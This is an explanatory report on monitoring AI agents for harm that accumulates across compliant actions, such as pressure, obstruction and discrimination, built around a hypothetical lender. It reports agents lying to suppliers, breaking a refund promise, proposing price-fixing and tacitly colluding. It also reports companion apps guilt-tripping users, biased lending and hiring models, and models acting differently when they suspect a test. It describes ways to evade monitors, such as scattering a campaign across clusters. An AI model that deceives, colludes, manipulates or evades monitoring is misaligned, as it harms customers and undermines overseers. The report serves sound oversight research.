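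Their evidence is more limited than that of Fish and colleagues. Each model had only three runs per prompt, and in one condition Sonnet's average was 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.69. With three firms, the scores fell to 0.36, 0.27 and 0.19. Clearly, not every language model colludes tacitly. Five of the nine models, all small open ones, scored below zero with two firms, meaning they cut prices so far that they earned less than ordinary competitors would.

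Collusion also breaks down in some markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes a match between a patient agent, with a δ of 0.95, and one that counted only current profit. As the inequality above predicts, the impatient agent had no reason to keep its price high, and the difference in patience undermined the collusion. But Fish and colleagues found that high prices persisted when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent. The effect seems to depend heavily on how the agents differ, and companies that ignore future profit are probably rare.

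Agents can also avoid competing by dividing up products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several goods to produce split the market between them without being told to and without communicating directly.

In these experiments, each price complied with the rules, and the harm appeared only when someone compared the prices with the competitive level. The researchers could calculate that level exactly because they had designed the market. Regulators of a real market have to estimate it, and even then, Lee and Park point out, they may be unable to tell which agent is responsible.

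### Goodbyes and sales pitches

Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner to talk to, provide evidence from products people use. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In roughly two out of five, the app responded with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss, though one app, Flourish, never did this.

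They also ran experiments in which 3,300 US adults chatted with a companion that used either these tactics or a neutral goodbye. The tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves.

A person can recognise most of these tactics by reading one reply, which is how the researchers could classify them. The apps may not have had a rule against guilt-tripping, so the messages may not have broken any rule, but a company could write one and check each message against it. A companion that always responds to a goodbye with a mild, friendly question would be harder to catch. No single question would fail a reasonable check, but someone who gets one every night may lose a lot of sleep. The experiments covered single chats, so they can't show how much harm builds up over months.

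*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It tested 14 language models with 660 prompts and used other models to judge whether each reply contained a dark pattern. On average, 48% of replies did. The most common pattern was "sneaking", in which the model changes the meaning of a text the user asked it to rephrase or summarise. It appeared in 79% of the relevant replies.

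Most of DarkBench's categories describe something wrong with a single reply, so they are evidence that models use manipulative techniques, but not that they do so through compliant actions. The exception is brand bias, the tendency to favour the developer's own products. Recommending its maker's product once may be the best answer a chatbot can give, but if it does so for nearly everyone, including people whom a rival product would suit better, it is steering them. A benchmark can measure how often this happens, but someone still has to decide how often would be fair, which is the same baseline problem the lender has with its reminders.

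### Loans and job applications

The closest evidence to the case of the lender's hardship plans comes from experiments on lending. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real loan applications and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score. Language models recommended more rejections and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical finances. To have the same chance of approval, a Black applicant would have needed a credit score roughly 120 points higher.

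A rejection of one of these files would usually look justified on its own. This is especially so because the gap was widest for applicants with low credit scores and for riskier loans, where a loan officer could always find a reason to reject. A reader can see that race made a difference only by comparing the paired versions of the same file. An instruction to make unbiased decisions closed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

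Hiring studies disagree about which groups models favour. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that rank résumés by how well they match a job description. The rankings favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in only 11%. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) asked chat models to decide whom to interview and added realistic details such as the company's name and culture. With these details, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%, and instructions to avoid bias no longer worked reliably.

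The two studies used different kinds of models, so both results can be right. A company that wants to monitor its agent therefore cannot assume the direction of the bias, and a short test without realistic details may miss the bias.

In all three studies, single decisions were plausible, and the unequal treatment appeared only when decisions were compared. But the models gave recommendations or rankings on separate files. None managed an application over weeks by asking for documents or deciding when to follow up. An agent with that freedom has more opportunities to treat people differently. The models are also one or two generations old.

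### Agents that run a business

In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and answering complaints. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, promised a customer a refund and then did not pay it. The agent also lied to suppliers to get better prices and, in a version with several competing agents, proposed that they all charge the same prices.

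Most of this behavior broke the rules. A check on each message could catch a lie to a supplier if it had access to the business's records, and an offer to fix prices is obvious to anyone who reads it. The refund is a little closer to the lender's case. The message promising it was polite and appropriate, but the refund was never paid. A per-action check has no action to block, but a monitor that compares promises with payments could catch the breach from that one customer's file.

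Compliance benchmarks provide even less direct evidence. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns laws and company policies into rules that software can check, and puts agents under pressure to break them, for example with urgent requests from a simulated chief executive. Its benchmark audits an agent's full trajectory, but against one rule at a time, so it too would miss the lender's pattern.

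### What is missing from real deployments

No public study appears to have taken the full log of an AI agent in commercial use, confirmed that its actions passed the company's checks, and then measured their combined harm. The farewell study tested live products, but from the outside and one conversation at a time. Choi and colleagues had data from a real lender, but their main result was about repayment, which doesn't show whether the calls wore borrowers down.

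Real pricing data give some reason for concern. Lee and Park cite a study of German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing algorithms. Fish and colleagues cite another, in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, and they note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun using generative AI for pricing. But those two studies were not about language-model agents, and markups can also rise because software is better at predicting what people will pay.

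The lack of evidence is a poor guide to how common the problem is. To detect the problem, a researcher would need records on thousands of customers, including which group each belongs to. Companies rarely share such records with outsiders and may not have looked for the problem themselves.

### When a model suspects a test

Most of the evidence therefore comes from tests, and current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

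Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring whether the model behaves differently because it considers that it might be in a test, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Reviewers used tools that read the model's internal states, and in 43% of transcripts they linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects, with some justification, that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

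Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. This contradicts the natural assumption that models behave better when they suspect a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one changed the results in opposite directions.

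A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did find that a model behaved better when told its task came from a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut 34% of the time in a task designed to tempt it, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task. It may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the model could learn from the added line what the benchmark measures as well as that the task belonged to one.

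Paired tests offer partial protection against the effects of a model suspecting that it is being tested. If both halves of a pair look equally artificial, suspicion should affect both, and the difference between them may remain. But a model that guesses the test's purpose, perhaps from seeing two nearly identical loan files with different names, could deliberately treat them alike. Auditors can make this less likely by putting the files in separate sessions and using realistic details, as Karvonen and Marks did.

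The problem also affects the thresholds a company sets. If the lender based its baseline on how often its agent put off closure requests in an exercise the agent recognised as a test, its monitor could raise alarms constantly after launch, or hardly ever.

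## How does a monitor decide which actions belong together?

A campaign-level monitor has to group actions before it can count or compare them. It can group them by session (one conversation with an agent), account, customer, agent, group of agents, or operator (the company that runs the agents). The choice matters because a pattern that is obvious under one grouping can disappear under another.

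### The choice of unit

The table gives examples from the lender's log.

| Unit | A pattern it shows | A pattern it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Six questions in one conversation about closing an account | Six questions spread over three conversations |
| Account | Daily reminders about a car loan | Four reminders a week about each of a customer's three accounts |
| Customer | All twelve of those reminders | A gap between groups in offers of hardship plans |
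| Agent | A chat agent that offers plans to 30% of one group and 24% of another | Messages that one customer gets from several agents |
| Group of agents | The combined messages of the collections and marketing agents | Opposite gaps in two agents, which cancel out |
| Operator | A gap across all the lender's decisions | Three lenders that each contact the same borrower five times a week |

A monitor that groups actions into small units can miss a pattern that is split across them. Suppose a monitor raises an alert when closing an account takes more than four exchanges. A customer answers two questions and gives up, then does the same on two later days, for a total of six exchanges. If the monitor restarts its count every session, it never counts more than two and raises no alert.

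Large units hide patterns by averaging. If 2,000 of the lender's customers are behind, and the agent contacts 1,700 of them once a week and the other 300 every day, it sends 3,800 messages a week. The average of 1.9 per late customer seems moderate, even though 300 people are getting seven. Gaps between groups can also cancel out. If a phone agent deals with as many people as the chat agent, but favours the second group by as much as the chat agent favours the first, the lender's overall offer rate is 27% for both groups, but people in the second group who use the chat still get fewer offers.

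So the lender needs to calculate the same figures for several units, even though every extra trigger brings more false alarms. The grouping itself is mostly easy, since each record carries a customer number and the name of the agent. (It can still go wrong, for instance if someone took out one loan as Kate Lee and another as Katherine Lee-Jones.)

Companies that provide AI models to the public have a harder time grouping actions, because a person who wants to hide a campaign can open new accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators try to identify who is behind suspicious activity and ban the accounts involved. They group actions by actor, but they can identify the actor only after an investigation. An automatic monitor has to connect accounts before anyone knows who owns them.

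### Linking requests by resemblance

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown and colleagues use a monitor that connects requests by their content. It is "stateful" because it keeps a record of earlier requests, and "online" because it works while new ones arrive. They tested it on cybersecurity attacks split across several agents and accounts.

The monitor handles each new request as follows:

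1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A standard monitor stops here.
2. Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. The monitor compares this embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of earlier requests. If the closest one is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly. If not, the request starts a new cluster.
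4. The cluster stores the request and its score, drops exact duplicates, and ranks what remains by suspicion.
5. The monitor escalates the request if its own score is high but not high enough for an outright refusal, or if the cluster has collected enough suspicion from other sessions.
6. For escalated requests only, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster and decides whether to allow it.

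The monitor adds up the k highest scores in a cluster and triggers a review if the total exceeds a threshold. With illustrative values of k = 5 and a threshold of 2.0, requests that score 0.30, 0.40, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 total 2.05 and trigger a review, though none would have done so alone. The monitor also requires k requests above a minimum score, so one or two alarming requests can't push a cluster over the threshold by themselves.

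Clustering also keeps the monitor fast. A monitor that had grouped a million requests into a thousand clusters would compare each new request with a thousand cluster centres instead of a million texts. Only the escalated requests wait for the second language model, and for about 99% of traffic the added delay was negligible.

The researchers hid the attacks among harmless records of coding agents and web chats. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

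| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive setting | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

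The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. In one comparison with 100 times as much harmless traffic, a measure of detection time fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4.

Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, since its lead is 6 to 12 percentage points at the lower ratio and about 11 at the higher one. In the table, both monitors catch fewer campaigns at similar settings when there is more harmless traffic. A large AI company probably handles far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so its results could well be worse than any of these.

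Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that changing vocabulary could scatter a campaign across neighbouring clusters and delay the review, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. In response, the researchers made the monitor search a set of related clusters for each request and show the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries. They acknowledge that an attacker who works hard at disguise can still get through.

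In the same exercise, the monitor unexpectedly caught repeated attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, because attackers reused variants of the same trick under different accounts. The monitor was more likely to raise a flag when it was given related material from other sessions. Earlier material from the same conversation also helped, but only up to a few thousand words. This is some evidence for linking records across sessions rather than giving a monitor longer transcripts.

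### Raising the alarm at the right moment

A monitor can detect a campaign and still be of little use if its alarm comes after the damage, or so early that it interrupts people who have done nothing wrong. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested the timing of alarms from 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful request into innocuous parts (a decomposition attack). In others, an email or other tool result contains a malicious instruction (a prompt injection). Each transcript covers a single run, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a monitor can link accounts.

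The researchers define a harm window for each harmful transcript, which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In their example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls anywhere from message 25 to message 68.

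Researchers usually score monitors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. These are the results for decomposition attacks with Gemma 4, an open model, as the monitor, and with thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts:

| What the monitor does | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
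|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the conversation and judges the tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the conversation and judges the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out quotations and judges those | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC has the worst timing. To see how this can happen, suppose the suspicion scores are 2, 5, 8, 9 in a harmful transcript and 1, 2, 3, 2 in a harmless one, and the harm window opens at the third message. Any threshold from 4 to 9 separates the two transcripts, so the AUC is 1. But a threshold of 4 or 5 flags the second message, before the agent has done anything harmful. Raising the threshold to 8 delays the first flag to the third message, but the monitor then misses other harmful transcripts whose scores never reach 8.

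Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them and found that many were on preparatory steps. Only one came before the transcript contained anything harmful, so calling these flags mistakes is a little harsh. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as timely raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points. However, the researchers chose the thresholds for timing on the same transcripts they used for the evaluation. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the timely share fell by about 12 points on average.

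The monitors also had trouble with refusals. The researchers copied harmful transcripts and changed them so that the agent refuses at the point where it originally committed to the harm. On most models, the monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, partly because the conversation sounded harmful.

All of this evidence is synthetic. One model wrote every agent message and simulated every tool result. Language models also marked where the harm began in the decomposition transcripts, and when two models marked the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message in only 67.5% of them.

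If models disagree about when a phishing attack begins, they will disagree more about the lender's case. The harmful part of a closure conversation could run roughly from the first question that serves only to delay until the customer gives up. An alarm at the second exchange would flag ordinary identity checks. An alarm after the customer gives up is too late for that person but in time for everyone who has yet to ask, whereas an alarm after data has been stolen is seldom in time for anyone. Reminders lack even these rough boundaries, because there is no message at which the agent commits to harm.

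### What companies run

A monitor can look across millions of conversations by having a language model summarise each one, then summarise batches of the summaries, until the result is short enough for a person to read. This works for topics that a summariser would normally include. A summary of an account-closure conversation might read "customer asked to close the account, agent asked for the reason", and leave out that this was the agent's sixth question. Unless someone asked for the number of questions at the start, it will be missing from every later summary too.

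Anthropic's current system links records more directly. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyse a rolling window of a company's traffic, across sessions and accounts, for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. The company's own staff review whatever the systems flag.

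Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported the start of the public beta in November. When the system finds a potential threat, it creates a "Safety Case" that security teams can load into their usual software. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. The system can also detect agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. The published examples don't include pressure on borrowers. OpenAI was testing a similar product in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). That product looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the text.

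Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview since September, comes closer to addressing the lender's problem because it looks for unusual behaviour as well as known kinds of attack. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Light statistical models search the logs for outliers, a slower analysis then examines the flagged sessions and produces a written explanation of its verdict, and the last layer examines individual tool calls. Like the monitor that Brown and colleagues built, it uses a lightweight first pass to select what gets more intensive analysis.

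*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example made up entirely of compliant actions. A user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The calls may produce no error and violate no explicit policy, but the pattern is unusual, and the system's first layer is meant to detect such patterns.

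Two features would limit what this system could do for the lender's customers. First, Google Cloud defines a finding's confidence score as the likelihood that a *session* contains a true anomaly, and no single session contains the gap in hardship plans. Second, the system looks for departures from the agent's normal behaviour, so if the agent asks every departing customer six questions, asking six would not register as unusual. Even the daily reminders might go undetected, since 300 of 2,000 late customers is 15%, a large share for an outlier.

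Google is working on a feature that would help with the second problem by letting customers write their own detectors, in plain language and fixed rules, and test them on past traffic. A lender could then set a limit of four exchanges, whatever its agent usually does. It is unclear whether such a rule could also add up exchanges over several sessions.

### The privacy cost of linking

A monitor can link a new record to an old one only if someone has kept the old one. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a detector that processes data in memory and stores nothing unless it finds an incident. That is good for privacy, but if such a detector finds nothing wrong with a session today, it will have no record of that session to compare with a related one next week.

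Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, in force since June 2026, Anthropic stores the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* allows storage for up to 90 days for abuse monitoring, and authorised employees may assess flagged prompts. Many of Anthropic's business customers found retention difficult to accept, especially in regulated industries, where strict rules may govern who can read a legal file or a drug-safety report. Anthropic designed new safeguards for these customers. The records can stay in the customer's own cloud storage under the customer's encryption keys, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them.

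How long a monitor stores actions also limits which campaigns it can find. Thirty days may be enough for a cyberattack, but if a borrower asks to close an account in January and again in March, a monitor that keeps records for 30 days treats the March request as the first.

The lender could keep records for longer by storing less about each action. To count reminders, it needs only a customer number, a date and the type of message. It could delete the text after a few weeks and keep those three fields for a year. Anthropic says it does something similar under some older zero-retention agreements, discarding the text but keeping the results of its safety classifiers. But once the text is deleted, nobody can use it to investigate a new question, such as whether the reasons for refusing hardship plans were genuine. Checking for unequal treatment also requires data on each customer's group, such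 as race or sex, and customers may object to the lender having that data more than to it keeping their messages.

Keeping records under the customer's control creates a different problem in the lender's case, because the customer who receives the flag is the lender, which profits from obstructing its borrowers. The borrowers and the regulator receive nothing. A bank whose stolen credentials are used by a thief, by contrast, is the victim and wants to know. The protection that keeps Anthropic's staff from reading confidential files would also keep them from noticing what the lender was doing.

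Detecting the broadest patterns intrudes most on privacy. To discover that three lenders each contact the same borrower five times a week, someone would have to combine the three companies' records, and the borrower might well object to that more than to the messages.

### When there is no forbidden goal

Most of the monitors above depend on some idea of what an attacker is trying to do. Brown and colleagues gave their language models a policy that named the forbidden kind of task, and a cluster went to the reviewing model only after some of its requests had looked slightly suspicious. A polite payment reminder should get a suspicion score close to zero, and so should five of them added together, so the lender's reminders would fill a cluster for years without being reviewed.

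Some details of the method would even work against the lender. The monitor drops exact duplicates, which is sensible when the reviewing model needs varied evidence, but it would keep only one of seven identical reminders sent to the same person. Clustering by meaning would also group the wrong actions, putting reminders to thousands of different customers in one cluster and splitting a single customer's reminders, plan requests and closure questions across three clusters.

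The clusters could still help sort actions into types. "May I ask why you're leaving?" and "Was there something we could have done better?" have few words in common, but an embedding would probably place them close together. The lender could use clusters to recognise a delaying question however the agent phrases it, then use the customer number to count how many each person received. The agent usually has no reason to disguise its wording, unless its training or instructions reward escaping the monitor.

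In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tried to avoid relying on known attacks by comparing an agent's behaviour with its purpose. They extracted an "Intent Profile" from a company's policies, the agent's role and its configuration. The profile sets out what the agent is for, which tools and data it may use, and what it must not do. They then had a model classify interactions as benign, out of scope, abusive or malicious. Giving the model the profile instead of the raw configuration raised its average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, from 45% to 79%. For out-of-scope requests, which involve no attack, the score rose from 8% to 76%.

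This removes the need for a forbidden goal, but it still judges one action at a time. An execution "preserves intent" when every action in it is consistent with the profile, and "drifts" when at least one is not. This is Stewart's test for single actions with a better standard for each action. A collections agent is meant to send reminders, so each reminder on its own would fit the profile. The definition lets the judge consider an action's context, which could include the number of earlier reminders, but somebody would still have to write a limit into the profile.

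The parts of misuse detection that carry over are mostly the stored history, the low-compute first pass and the careful second reading. The first pass would look for high counts or long delays instead of suspicious words. To detect pressure, a language model could do the second reading, reviewing everything the lender sent to one person in a month and judging whether it was reasonable as a whole. This seems promising, but none of the experiments above tested it.

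The same reader would be much less help with discrimination, which appears only when someone compares customers or groups.

Obstruction is difficult for a different reason. The monitor has to detect that an event never happened. The lender's monitor would have to open a record when a customer first asks to close an account and add every later contact about the request, whichever agent or channel handles it. The record would have to stay open until the account closes or the customer withdraws the request. Without this record, a customer who gives up looks the same in the log as one who changed their mind.

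## How are pressure and obstruction measured over many contacts?

Once the lender's monitor keeps all of a customer's contacts in one record, someone has to decide how to count two harms that can build up across them, pressure and obstruction. Pressure is repeated contact that pushes someone towards a choice, and obstruction is a series of steps or delays that keeps someone from something they asked for. Researchers who study dark patterns in interface design have ways to examine both, because many of these patterns work over several screens and look harmless on any one of them.

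### Following a user from page to page

Most earlier research on dark patterns examined static screenshots. *Getting Trapped in Amazon's "Iliad Flow"* (Gray, Mildner and Gairola, 2025) sets out a method called temporal analysis, in which an analyst follows a user through a whole process and looks for dark patterns at three levels. The right-hand column applies the levels to the lender.

| Level | What the analyst looks for | Equivalent in the lender's log |
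|---|---|---|
| Within a page | Misleading buttons, or appeals to urgency or guilt | One message from the agent |
| Across pages | Repeated prompts and extra steps on the way to a goal | All exchanges about one closure request |
| Across the service | Joining made easy and leaving made hard, over all devices and channels | Everything the lender's agents do, from opening an account to closing it |

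The analyst names each pattern using a standard vocabulary, links it to particular buttons, text or transitions, and notes which patterns repeat or occur together. Some patterns exist only at the higher levels. For example, "adding steps" describes a whole journey, so the analyst can't find it by examining a single page.

### Six clicks to leave Amazon Prime

Gray and colleagues developed the method on Amazon's old process for cancelling Prime, its paid membership. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, sued Amazon in 2023 over how people joined and left. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), joining took one or two clicks. From 2016 until about April 2023, cancelling on a computer took at least six:

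| Click | Button | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Prime Membership", the eleventh link in the third column of a menu | The main Prime account page |
| 2 | "Manage Membership" | A menu with "End Membership" as the last of three choices |
| 3 | "End Membership" | A summary of the Prime services the person had used, with links to use them again |
| 4 | "Continue to Cancel" | Discounts and other payment plans |
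| 5 | "Continue to Cancel" | Five choices, of which only the last cancelled at once |
| 6 | "End Now" | The membership ended |

A reviewer could defend most of these screens one at a time, since some people want a discount or a reminder. Within a page, Gray and colleagues object mainly to the emphasis, such as a "Remind Me Later" button that stood out more than the button for continuing. The repetition is visible only across pages. By the end, a subscriber had seen the reminder option four times and the option to keep the membership three times, and choosing either meant starting again. Across the service, people could join through a Fire TV but could not cancel there, and Amazon required customer service staff to steer people who contacted them to the online process.

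The FTC counted four pages in this process, while Gray and colleagues counted five. The difference is harmless here, but a monitor needs a fixed definition of a step to compare step counts. For the lender's agent, a step could be any question the customer must answer before the request moves forward. Counting questions is safer than counting messages because an agent can put six questions into one message.

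Temporal analysis can't measure how many people a process stopped. Gray and colleagues worked from screenshots in the FTC's complaint, and their claim that one dark pattern amplifies another rests on expert judgement, not measurement. They also say the method takes too much reconstruction for large sweeps. *Deception by Design* (2026) applies it to a 12-step order at a McDonald's kiosk and keeps the work manageable by tracing one hurried customer's path instead of every branch. Amazon's subscribers all went through much the same pages, but the lender's agent writes a new conversation for each customer. An expert could study a few of these conversations to decide what to count, but software would have to do the counting.

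The FTC alleges that Amazon judged its Prime cancellation process by how many cancellations it prevented. The public version of the complaint redacts the share of people who clicked "End Membership" in 2020 and did not cancel. According to internal documents obtained by Insider and mentioned in Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*, cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the process. Other changes may have contributed to the drop, since the figure only compares cancellations before and after.

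Amazon settled in September 2025, shortly after a jury trial began. The FTC announced a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people affected by unwanted enrolment or deferred cancellation. Amazon must also let people cancel by the same method they used to join, and the process must not be difficult, costly or time-consuming. The defendants neither admit nor deny the allegations, except as specifically stated in the FTC's *Stipulated Final Order* (2025). In Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), a spokesman said the company works "incredibly hard" to make joining and cancelling clear and simple. No jury decided whether six clicks were too many, and much of the money relates to how people joined, so the case doesn't establish how many clicks count as obstruction.

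### What the law says about leaving

US law doesn't supply one either. The main federal statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, requires companies to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *FTC Alleges Amazon Prime Subscription and Cancellation Screens Violate Federal Law*. The statute doesn't specify how many steps a simple mechanism can have.

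In 2024 the FTC issued a more specific "click to cancel" rule that would have required companies to make leaving a subscription as easy as joining. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, before its main requirements took effect. The FTC can still enforce the older statute, as it did against Amazon two months later.

The EU has gone further in one respect, with a 2023 directive (2023/2673) that requires a business selling through a website or app to offer an online function for withdrawing from the contract. Member states had to apply this from 19 June 2026. The function covers only early withdrawal, usually within 14 days, so it would not help a borrower who wants to close an account after three years.

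### What happens when the prompts keep coming

Unlike a log alone, an experiment can measure how people would have chosen without the extra prompts. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports two such experiments on large samples of US adults. The figures here come from slides that Strahilevitz (2022) presented under the same title to California's privacy regulator.

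In the first experiment, participants answered questions about privacy for ten minutes. The researchers then told them, falsely, that they had been signed up for a data-protection plan that was free at first but would later charge a monthly fee. Participants could keep the plan or decline it, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions of that choice.

The control group got a plain choice. The mild version offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options", and anyone who picked the second then had to either accept or state that they did not wish to protect their data. The aggressive version began with the same two screens, then showed people who still refused up to three screens of text with countdown timers, followed by a prompt on which "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

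| Version | Accepted | Accepted, if quitting the survey counts as refusing | Quit the survey | Expressed anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% | Not given | 5.7% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% | 11.1% | 12.8% |

The first two screens were the same in the mild and aggressive versions, so the later screens account for the rise from 26% to 42%. Out of every 100 people, about 74 would have got past the first two screens without giving in, and about 16 of those then gave in on the later ones. That is roughly one in five, or one in six if people who quit count as refusing. The effect therefore grew with the amount of pressure, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding screens, because the aggressive version also added timers and a confusing prompt.

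Other evidence suggests that a single extra step matters. In a field experiment with cookie banners, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) found that hiding options behind one more click had a larger effect than the other dark patterns they tried, including purely visual ones.

The anger figures may be the most useful part of the first experiment for someone building a monitor. The mild version more than doubled acceptances but left anger almost unchanged, so a lender that waits for complaints could miss a lot of pressure. The aggressive version worsened mood only among people who declined, so a satisfaction survey sent only to customers who stayed would not detect the change.

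Checking messages for false statements would not help much either, because an agent can keep asking questions without lying. Strahilevitz lists obstruction and nagging among the dark patterns that rarely or never involve fraud.

The second experiment, with 3,777 participants, varied the patterns and the price separately. Raising the fee from $8.99 to $38.99 a month made no significant difference to acceptance (19.8% against 17.3%). Dark patterns had a larger effect on people with less education, raising acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among those with no more than a high school diploma, compared with a rise from 17.8% to 22% among those with a degree. An average over all customers would understate the effect on people with less education.

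### Seven calls in seven days

US law does set a numerical limit on debt collectors' phone calls, at seven calls in seven days. Under the same rule, Regulation F, a collector who has spoken to someone about a debt also presumptively breaks the rule by calling again about it within seven days, counting the day of the conversation as the first. After a conversation on Thursday 13 August, the collector can call again on Thursday 20 August.

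Evidence can overturn the presumption in either direction. In its commentary, the CFPB gives reasons why a collector who stayed within the limits might still have harassed someone:

- The collector made all seven calls in one day, or called twice within five minutes.
- The person had already said that they didn't owe the debt, refused to pay it or didn't want further contact.
- The collector had been abusive earlier, or had called at an inconvenient time or place.

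A collector who went over the limits can point to other facts, such as a customer's request for information, a dropped call, or a late fee due the next day. A monitor that stores only the number of calls can't distinguish these cases. It also needs the time of each call, the reason for it, and what the customer said.

Overturning the presumption that a collector complied requires proof of intent to annoy, abuse or harass. But the CFPB assumes for this purpose that collectors intend the natural consequences of their actions. That assumption would make the rule easier to apply to a company that uses an AI agent, because a regulator would not need to find evidence of a plan to harass anyone, either in the agent's reasoning or a manager's emails.

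The limit applies to each debt separately, so someone with three debts at the same collector could get 21 calls in a week without any debt exceeding the limit. This is another form of the problem of whether to count by account or by customer.

Text messages and emails do not count as calls, although a voicemail delivered without ringing the phone does. The general ban on harassment still covers texts and emails, but it sets no numerical limit. The CFPB gives the example of a collector who sends numerous unsolicited texts a day for several days to someone who never replies. This would probably break the ban, but the CFPB does not say how many texts are "numerous". The one clear limit therefore largely doesn't apply to an agent that mostly writes messages, so the lender has to set its own limit.

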